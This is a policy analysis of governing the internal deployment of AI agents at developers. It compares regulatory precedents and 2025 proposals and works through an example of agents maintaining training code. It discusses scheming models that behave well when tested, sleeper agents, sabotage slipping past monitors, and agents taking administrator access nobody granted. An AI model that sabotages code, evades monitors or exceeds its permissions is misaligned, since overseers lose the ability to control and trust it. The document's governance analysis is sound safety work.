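**Dangerous pathogens and toxins.** A laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it may possess certain agents, such as the Ebola virus. It must submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment. The requirement applies whatever the laboratory wants the agent for, including research.

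A company normally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it manufactures a new chemical for commercial purposes. It doesn't have to do so if it makes the chemical solely for research and development, and makes no more than the research reasonably needs. It must still review what it knows about the health risks and warn the people who may come into contact with the chemical, including its employees.

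Companies can also get an exemption for test marketing, which means supplying a new chemical to a limited number of potential customers. They have to show the EPA that this won't create an unreasonable risk. The application states the maximum quantity, the maximum number of people who will receive the chemical or come into contact with it, and how long the trial will last.

A manufacturer can test an unregistered pesticide if it first gets an experimental use permit from the EPA. It must submit the results of any appropriate earlier tests, including tests of effects on plants and animals other than the target pest. The EPA can refuse the permit if the safety data are inadequate.

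These examples show that use before sale can be regulated. They can't show that such regulation is normal, because Stix and colleagues deliberately looked for cases where pre-sale use is both possible and regulated. They also don't show that the rules work well, which would require evidence on accidents and on research that the paperwork prevented.

Pathogen regulations are the strictest precedent but probably the worst fit. A regulator can put Ebola on a list because scientists already know what it does. A new AI model has no such record, and its developer may discover an important ability only after months of use. Regulators could instead list combinations of ability and access, such as strong hacking skills plus an internet connection.

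The chemical rules fit better, and their research exemption is narrower than it looks. A company that uses any amount of the substance for a commercial purpose other than research and development must submit the normal notice. By analogy, a small team studying a new model in a sealed environment would be exempt from prior approval, but would still have to assess the risks and warn people who might be affected. An agent that writes code for a product on sale would not qualify for the exemption. Tens of thousands of agents working on the next commercial model probably shouldn't qualify either, even though their developer would certainly describe that work as research.

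Quantity is harder to define for AI than for chemicals, because a company can turn one copy of an agent into a thousand in minutes. A limit would have to cover how many copies run at once or how much computing power they use together.

### Delay has risks too

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that strong versions, which require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely, are paralysing. Every option creates some risk, including regulation and doing nothing, so a strong version applied consistently would forbid them all.

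The objection applies directly to internal agents. Delaying an agent that finds security flaws before criminals do could allow a severe attack. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require precaution, the developer must both delay the agent and not delay it.

Saying that the check is about one danger and the security flaws are about another gives no reason to ignore a plausible harm that the check itself would cause. Steel rightly makes this objection to the philosopher Per Sandin's defense of the precautionary principle, which is roughly that the principle applies to whichever danger is at issue.

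Steel's own requirement of consistency gives a better answer. According to the encyclopedia, he would first set a safety target and then choose the lowest standard of evidence that doesn't also rule out the precaution. Requiring only that a harm be possible is too low a standard here, because it counts against both the agent and the delay. A standard based on past misuse or credible tests works better, because agents have broken into real companies, while there seems to be no evidence that a two-week delay has caused comparable harm. If criminals were already using an equally strong model and the agent was finding the flaws they exploited, the same standard might count against the delay too. The developer could then give the agent narrow access for defensive work and withhold the rest.

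In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein objects to taking precautions against everything at once, but he accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. He compares this to spending against terrorism. A check on a few dangerous permissions is much more modest than the blanket precaution he rejects.

Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in 2006, arguing that any serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. Stewart (2025) returns to that argument in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. According to the encyclopedia, Randall replies that Peterson assumes people can list all the possible outcomes, rank them and estimate their relative likelihood. Developers can't do this for a new agent, so the proof has limited force here, although it does give a good reason not to treat precaution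 as a precise formula.

Past cases give some reason to worry more about acting too late than about acting too cautiously. Steel compared cases in which governments ignored early warnings with cases that critics call excessive precaution. He found that late responses had often led to serious, lasting harm, while many of the supposedly excessive measures were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Those cases mostly concern the environment and health, so they are only suggestive for AI. Critics of AI regulation expect it to do much more damage than such measures did. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper that applies the precautionary principle to AI, notes the complaint that California's earlier bill SB 1047 would inevitably discourage innovation. Like the label, a 14-day check is at least easy to reverse, since the company can stop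 doing it if it proves useless.

### Safety research needs access

A strict rule against internal access could make later models more dangerous, because researchers can't learn how to control a model they aren't allowed to use.

This objection is strong against a ban on access but much weaker against checks on permissions. Most safety research doesn't require public internet access, and very little of it requires permission to change the company's real monitoring software. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether an agent would disable its monitor can run the test on a copy of the monitor.

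Developers could follow the chemical rules and exempt small-scale research from the full check, provided it stays contained. Containment is essential because testing caused the worst known harm to outsiders in 2026. The exemption should depend on what the agents can reach, since nearly any work at an AI company can be called safety research. For example, making a model follow instructions better helps with safety and also makes it a better product.

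Delaying genuine safety work can also harm outsiders, and the earlier calculation should include that harm. If a two-week wait meant that researchers found a serious fault two weeks later, the check could even do more harm than good. That is another reason to let a small team start work immediately in a sealed environment while the check continues.

### What counts as a grant

Permissions at a large company can change every day. An engineer connects an agent to a new database, someone raises its spending limit, and another team lets the agent start jobs on a larger cluster. If each change required a 14-day check, the company would never finish checking. Even one check a month would take 168 days and cost $3.36 billion a year at the rates in the example.

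A workable rule would cover only the important grants of autonomy. Charnock and colleagues give examples of internal uses that a developer might prohibit, such as putting code into live products without approval, accessing customer data unsupervised, changing a model's own weights, and using clusters of AI chips. The list is a good starting point for deciding which grants need a check. Access to chips probably needs a cap rather than a ban, because agents need some chips to run experiments.

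Small changes can still add up. Ten successive increases of 10% would turn 500 agents into about 1,300. To address this, the company could borrow from the test marketing rules and get approval for a fixed set of limits, such as 500 agents working for up to eight hours without human steering and with no internet access. Staff could change permissions freely within those limits. Going beyond any of them would require a new check, and the company would measure every change against the last full check instead of against yesterday's settings.

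Agents sometimes gain access that nobody granted, as when OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a shared service. No definition of a grant covers these cases, so a company also needs to detect when an agent exceeds its approved limits and stop it, however it gained the access. Retraining can make the model more capable while its permissions stay the same, so the limits should expire after a significant update or after 90 days, the longest interval that Charnock and colleagues would allow between reports.

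Companies would still have to judge which updates are significant, but they already make this kind of decision for human employees, whose access also changes as they move between projects.

### Less careful rivals

Stix and colleagues describe AI research automation as a winner-takes-all contest, in which the leading companies can use their lead to extend it. If so, a careful developer might lose more than 14 days by waiting. Outsiders might also be worse off if its caution let a reckless rival take the lead.

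Whether a check makes people safer overall depends partly on how risky the rival is. Suppose, for illustration, that only the leading company's agents can cause a disaster and that the careful company leads. Its risk is 3% without a check and 1.8% with one that prevents 40% of failures. The rival's risk is 6%. The check then makes people safer overall unless the delay it causes gives the rival more than about a 29% chance of taking the lead. If the rival's risk were 30%, that threshold would be only about 4%, and the careful company might be right to skip the check.

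A single 14-day check is unlikely to change who leads unless the race is very close. It would use up about 8% of a six-month lead, or less in practice, because staff could keep working with the previous model. Repeated long checks are a more serious concern, especially if AI progress is speeding up. A developer that is only two weeks ahead could justify a one-day check much more easily than a long one.

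The argument is easy to abuse, because each company can regard its rivals as the reckless ones. A developer that relies on it should have to explain which rival it means, why that rival is more dangerous, and how much of its lead it would lose by doing the check. Openness can also add to the competitive pressure. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly reveals a large shift of computing power to internal use, its competitors may feel forced to speed up their own AI research.

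A rule covering every developer in a country would remove most of the disadvantage among domestic rivals, since each company would face the same delay, but foreign rivals could still skip the check.

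## How the 2025 proposals would govern internal deployment

A rule that covers every developer has to specify who checks an agent, when they check it, and who can refuse to approve it. The commitments that 16 major AI companies made at the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul were much vaguer. As Delaney and colleagues note, the companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. An engineer couldn't use that promise to determine whether a particular agent may start work.

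Three proposals from 2025 were more specific. Stix and colleagues designed a procedure for approving internal use. METR wanted developers to test, monitor and disclose earlier. Acharya and Delaney focused on security and on what the US government can see of internal use.

### Apollo's approval procedure

The framework that Stix and colleagues published in April 2025 splits responsibility between two bodies inside the developer. An Internal Deployment Team evaluates the model and reports its findings, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board decides whether the company may use it. The people who test the model don't make the final decision, and neither do the researchers who are eager to use it, provided the company sets up the arrangement properly.

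The process begins when a model reaches a trigger that the company defined beforehand, such as a score on a test of AI research. Otherwise, the company could always wait for the results and choose a threshold that its model hasn't reached.

A trigger can be one of the smaller abilities that make up a dangerous one. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes related work on these "precursory capabilities", which could serve as more granular tripwires in frontier safety policies. For sabotage of training code, plausible precursors are noticing that a task is a test and finding the software that monitors the agent. A developer that tested for these would get some warning before a model could carry out the sabotage.

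The company would issue a system card before internal use begins, rather than at release. It would also write a safety case, which must explain why the company considers any bad results on the card acceptable. For example, if the model tried to switch off a monitor in 2 of 1,000 tests, the company might explain that the agent will not have permission to change the real monitor.

If the board approves the model, an internal usage policy sets who may use it and for what. The policy covers AI systems as well as people, which is a strength of the framework. For example, an older agent that isn't allowed to change the training code could still get it changed by sending requests to a newer agent that is, unless the policy restricts who may instruct the newer agent.

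Monitoring and regular review follow approval. The framework also includes disclosure to government, so that officials know about models that customers have never seen. Finally, it includes plans for disasters that the other measures fail to prevent. A useful disaster plan would settle in advance who can stop the agents, which systems go offline and which officials the company calls, because these decisions are hard to make well in the first hour of an emergency.

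### METR's case for starting earlier

METR's January 2025 recommendations are closer to a set of priorities than a procedure. METR wants developers to make early forecasts, test models before widespread internal use, and secure the weights of their current models before developing more powerful ones. Under the last recommendation, a developer with weak security would have to improve it before training a model that thieves would want more.

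To address misuse by staff and misbehaviour by agents, METR recommends better monitoring, alignment and AI control, which limits the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. A developer could follow this advice without formally reviewing whether an agent should get access. That makes it easier to adopt than Apollo's procedure, but it also leaves nobody clearly responsible when an agent gets access too soon.

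METR calls for more public disclosure. Developers would publish how they decide whether to build larger models, how they disclose dangerous capabilities, and how they reduce the risks from development and internal use. Independent experts would scrutinise those measures, and much stronger whistleblower protection would help show whether companies follow their own policies.

Disclosure needn't mean announcing each ability as soon as it appears. METR compares such abilities to newly discovered software flaws, which responsible researchers don't publish immediately. The comparison helps with a hacking ability that defenders can prepare for, but less with deciding when to disclose that a company has automated much of its research, because no patch would make that news safe to publish.

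### Acharya and Delaney's case for security

Acharya and Delaney argue that, as the risks grow, AI companies should learn from the strict security common in nuclear and biological research. They want government, universities and industry to develop security measures specifically for AI. They also recommend that the US government expand its evaluations of internal systems and give developers intelligence support against foreign states.

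The same two researchers made several more concrete suggestions in a separate article, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025):

- The government should require companies to disclose more about their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they secure them.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, should extend its voluntary evaluations to earlier stages of development.
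- Agencies should share intelligence about attackers' methods, stage mock attacks of the kind a state could mount, and help companies to reach the highest level of security.
- Key staff might need security clearances if their company's models have national security implications.

The article uses a scale of five security levels that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. Level 1 protects against amateur hackers, while level 5 should withstand the world's best attackers and includes measures comparable to those that protect nuclear weapons. Google described Gemini 2.5 as "aligned with" level 2. According to the article, outsiders can't tell exactly where each company stands.

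According to AI Frontiers, Level 5 would cost more than any single company could reasonably pay. Completely isolated networks also slow development and may put off staff who are used to a more open workplace. Fixing a flaw in free software that every developer uses helps competitors too, so each company would rather let another one fix it. Security takes a long time to build, so starting after a serious theft would be too late.

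These are good reasons for public money and government help. An isolated network restricts AI agents as well as spies, but security clearances don't protect against agents, because the vetting relies on records, such as employment history, that a model doesn't have.

The article argues that a foreign state that wants to reach the front of the field would have to steal internal models while they are new. Delaney and colleagues wrote in a later guide (2026) that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public model's weights, and may be harder. The two claims are in some tension, but both can be true because the article is about the value of the stolen model and the guide is about the difficulty of the theft. Together they suggest that a developer shouldn't relax its security on the day of release, even though the most attractive target by then is probably a newer model.

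AI Frontiers also sees a benefit in the time before release, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". Security firms could use the new model to find and fix flaws before criminals get anything similar, but only if somebody outside the company knows that the model exists. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview for similar defensive work.

### The proposals compared

| Question | Stix and colleagues | METR | Acharya and Delaney, with their article |
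|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | A threshold that the company defined beforehand | Forecasts of dangerous capabilities; the approach of widespread internal use | Growing capability, with stronger safeguards near human level on sensitive tasks |
| Does it come before access? | Yes | Yes for widespread use; security comes before more powerful models | Partly; government tests would move earlier than release |
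| Does it limit permissions or only users? | Users, including AI systems, and the purposes they may pursue | Neither directly; it relies on monitoring and control | Mostly people, through security and possible clearances |
| Who can refuse? | The company's overseeing board | The developer, under outside scrutiny | The developer, unless government standards bind it |
| What do outsiders learn? | Government receives information about internal use | The public learns the company's policies and how it handles dangerous capabilities | Government learns about capabilities, internal use and security plans |

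Apollo's procedure is the only one of the three built around deciding whether a particular model may go into use, so it is the closest to the precautionary rule discussed earlier. But even its usage policy approves purposes without limiting permissions. An agent approved for "improving the training code", for example, could have permission only to suggest changes, or permission to alter a training run in progress. A company that adopts the procedure has to turn each approved purpose into a list of technical rights, or the agent may end up with whatever rights are convenient.

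The proposals are mostly compatible. METR's conditions for further training apply before there is a model for the board Apollo proposes to consider, and Acharya and Delaney deal with attackers whom a board can't stop by refusing permission. The proposals conflict mainly over disclosure. METR wants much of the information made public, because the public bears the risk. A government that regards internal models as a national advantage to protect would probably prefer to receive the same information in secret.

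*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, another proposal from April 2025, is narrower. It sets out four minimum safeguards for when agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Under one, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as those processes become automated. Under another, they should have robust tools to detect agents flagrantly misusing computing power. Both would apply to the next example.

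### A new model for the training code

Suppose a research team wants a new model to maintain its company's training code. The team proposes using 200 agents to edit the code, run experiments and merge about 4,000 changes a week without a person approving each one. The numbers in this example are invented.

A year ago, the company decided that any model able to complete at least half of a set of day-long tasks from the company's codebase would need approval before working on training. The new model completes 58% of them, so the proposal goes to the Internal Deployment Team. Testing on the company's own code makes sense because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, public tests may not capture how capable a model is with the specific systems it can access.

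The team spends ten days on its evaluation. It finds that the model can hide a flaw in training code. It also tests the model in honeypots, staged situations where the model seems to have a chance to misbehave unwatched, and the model misbehaves in 3 of 2,000 runs. The team then plants faulty changes to test the automated monitor, which catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of sound changes.

At 4,000 changes a week, the monitor would raise about 40 false alarms. If each takes half an hour to check, that is 20 hours of work a week, which the company can easily staff. If the company made the monitor stricter, so that it caught 99% of faulty changes but also flagged 10% of sound ones, staff would have about 400 false alarms to check each week. That would take 200 hours, or five full-time reviewers. Their salaries would still be worth paying, because this code shapes every later model.

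The company's response to a catch matters as much as the catch rate. Suppose the model tries to sabotage the code ten times and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching each attempt. If staff treat each catch as an ordinary bug and let the agents carry on, there is a 65% chance that at least one attempt gets through. If they stop the agents at the first catch, that chance falls to 10%. Both figures assume that the monitor's misses are independent, but a model that found a reliable blind spot could use it every time.

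The team reports these results in a system card. It can't argue in its safety case that the model is unable to cause harm, because the tests showed that the model can hide a flaw. The honeypot results give some evidence about the model's motives, but the team still has to explain three bad runs. Its argument therefore has to rely largely on limiting the model's opportunities to cause harm.

Delaney and colleagues suggest that a safety case for internal use should show that it poses no meaningfully greater marginal risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools. That standard is reasonable for the risk of a model helping an insider build a biological weapon, because the insider might get similar help from a public model. It fits this case badly because no public model has permission to change the company's training code, so nearly all the risk is additional. The board would do better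 to compare the proposal with letting the agents suggest changes while people merge them.

The overseeing board can approve the proposal, refuse it or approve a narrower version. In this case, it lets the agents edit a separate copy of the code and run experiments up to a fixed limit on computing power. A person must approve each merge. The agents may not touch the monitor or the tests the company uses to judge its models.

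Human approval can easily become a formality, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations* acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. The example shows that lack of time is one reason. If ten reviewers had to approve 4,000 changes in a five-day week, each would get 80 a day, or six minutes per change. To allow half an hour for each, the board would have to cap merges at 800 a week, and any further changes the agents proposed would have to wait.

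The usage policy names 30 researchers who may give the agents work. Other agents may report failures to these agents but may not instruct them. The company sends the system card and safety case to government before the agents start, so officials at least know about the plan in time to ask questions.

After eight weeks, reviewers have found no sabotage, and the research team asks the board to let the agents merge small changes by themselves. This would be a new permission, so the team should have to make its case again. The eight weeks are useful evidence about how the agents behave when people check their merges, but weaker evidence about how they would behave when nobody does, especially if the model can detect whether its merges are being checked.

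Then an engineer notices that a change from the fifth week weakened a filter on training data. Two reviewers had missed the problem. Under the disaster plan, the company stops the agents, freezes all merges, pauses the training run that uses the code and informs the government. Staff then have to find out whether the change was a mistake and whether there are others like it. If the run began in the sixth week, it has used the weakened filter from the start, and the company may have to restart it.

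The procedure limited the fault's consequences, though it didn't prevent the fault. The agents had no permission to alter the monitor, and the cap on merges left at most 6,400 changes to search after eight weeks, instead of 32,000. The company would also need engineers who still understand how the filter is supposed to work, because otherwise it would have to rely on the model it most suspects of causing the fault to help investigate.

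METR's recommendations would have produced similar tests and monitoring here, and would also have let the public know how the company makes such decisions. Acharya and Delaney's recommendations would have made it harder to steal the code or the model, and might have let government testers examine the model themselves. Neither would necessarily have produced the cap on merges, which the board set when it had to decide on one particular proposal.

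### Where the procedure could fail

The weakest point is probably the evidence that a model isn't scheming. A scheming model has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks the team is testing it, so the team may report a clean result to a board that can't tell it is wrong. AI Frontiers recounts 2024 research showing that developers could create "sleeper agent" models that passed all safety tests and misbehaved only under specific conditions. Because the researchers built this behaviour in deliberately, the result shows that tests can miss such a model, but not that one is likely to arise by accident.

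Suppose the board thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model schemes. The tests catch 60% of scheming models and wrongly fail 5% of honest ones. If the model passes, the chance that it schemes falls to about 2.2%. But if models can usually recognise a test, so that the tests catch only 20% of schemers, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4.2%. The board's report would look the same in both cases, but in the second the board would have learned almost nothing from it.

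Apollo Research has become more worried about this. In May 2026, it argued that models' awareness of being tested can undermine security assessments, and that evaluators need deeper "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Apollo's business is testing models, so it benefits from better access, but the argument is sound because tests of behaviour alone can't easily distinguish a safe model from one that acts safely only when it detects a test.

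A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence, and developers can spoil it by accident. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic unintentionally trained models against their own reasoning in at least two incidents, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training may teach a model to write more acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Anthropic was unsure how much the Mythos Preview incident had affected that model's reasoning.

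Developers can partly compensate by testing the safeguards instead of the model's intentions. Anthropic deliberately trains misaligned models, including overt saboteurs and deceptive ones, and checks whether its monitoring detects them. This test can be informative even if the new model is dishonest, but the artificial saboteurs must resemble a real one, which nobody can guarantee for a model more capable than any before it.

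Even with perfect evidence, the board might not refuse the proposal. If the company's leaders appoint the board's members, they can choose people who share their priorities and replace those who cause trouble. A refusal may cost the company millions of dollars a day, and the members will know this. The board also depends on the testing team's reports and on researchers to bring it the proposal in the first place.

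Adding outside members would help if the company couldn't dismiss them for voting no. Letting the team's members take a disagreement directly to the board or a regulator would also help, which is one reason METR's whistleblower protection complements Apollo's procedure. Publishing how many proposals the board had refused or narrowed would take little effort and reveal little of commercial value. A long run of unconditional approvals would be a reason to look more closely, though it wouldn't prove that the board was weak.

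An agent's permissions may also widen after approval. A one-time board vote could miss such changes, which is the defect Kwon and Casper criticise in fixed-point compliance checks. The reporting rules that Delaney and colleagues propose would let a developer wait until the next quarterly report to disclose a single new tool. That spares a regulator hundreds of trivial reports, but a board would need to know much sooner about a tool that gives an agent access to a live training run.

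A permission can become more dangerous without anyone changing it. In the training-code example, the agents are allowed to run experiments on a separate copy of the code. If another team later uses that copy to train a small model for customers, the agents' permissions stay the same, but their edits now affect a model that customers use. The board would therefore also need to review changes to the systems around the agents, and the engineers who make those changes may not know the board exists.

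If the company sets its triggers too high, the proposal never reaches the team and none of this happens. Suppose the trigger is the ability to do eight-hour tasks, and the company tests for it every four months. AI Frontiers cited an estimate in 2025 that the length of task models can do doubles every seven months. At that rate, a model that just missed the trigger could be followed, before the next test, by one that can do tasks of nearly 12 hours. If the length doubles every four months, the figure is nearly 16 hours. The company should therefore set its trigger well below the level that worries it, or test every new model before anyone uses it.

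A trigger based only on capability can also miss a weaker model with dangerous access. A model that completes 45% of the day-long tasks would escape review in the example, but it could still damage the training code if 200 copies had permission to merge changes. Making permission to change training code a separate trigger would catch this case. It would also be much easier to apply, because the company can check an agent's permissions without running tests.

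### What had been adopted by late 2026

By November 2026, developers and governments had taken up many of the proposals' elements, though often in a weaker form.

| Proposed element | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing before internal use | In use at OpenAI and Anthropic, though no law requires a company to get approval |
| An internal body that can refuse | Partly adopted; OpenAI has an advisory group and a board committee, but they may not see every case |
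| System card before internal use | Not standard; Anthropic published the card for Mythos Preview six weeks after internal use began |
| Safety case | Partly adopted; Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, and OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Widely adopted at both companies |
| Disclosure to government | In force in California through periodic summaries; New York and Illinois follow from 2027 |
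| Stronger whistleblower protection | Partly adopted in California, with Illinois to follow |
| Legal duty to report which agents hold which permissions | Not adopted in the state laws |
| Security against the most capable attackers | Not established; Anthropic said in February that sophisticated insiders were beyond its current defences |

Companies have most widely adopted measures, such as monitoring, that they can run by themselves and that also protect their own systems. Measures that would give outsiders a say have made less progress. OpenAI and Anthropic can both stop an agent before it gets access, but outsiders still have no comparable power over internal use.

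Disaster planning is harder to judge. OpenAI can now stop its research models within seconds, and the state laws require reports of critical safety incidents. Both are useful in a response, but officials who receive a report would still have to work out with the company what each should do, which a joint plan would have settled in advance.

The US government has moved towards the earlier testing that Acharya and Delaney wanted, but the testing is voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409. According to the America First Policy Institute, it lets the government test powerful new models for up to 30 days before their developers plan to release them to other trusted partners. Agencies including the National Security Agency will use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify.

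The order still counts its 30 days of government testing back from a release. If it had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, the 30 days would have begun on 8 March, because Anthropic announced partner access on 7 April. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since 24 February, 12 days before government testers would have started. The 30 days would never begin for a model that its developer never plans to share with anyone.
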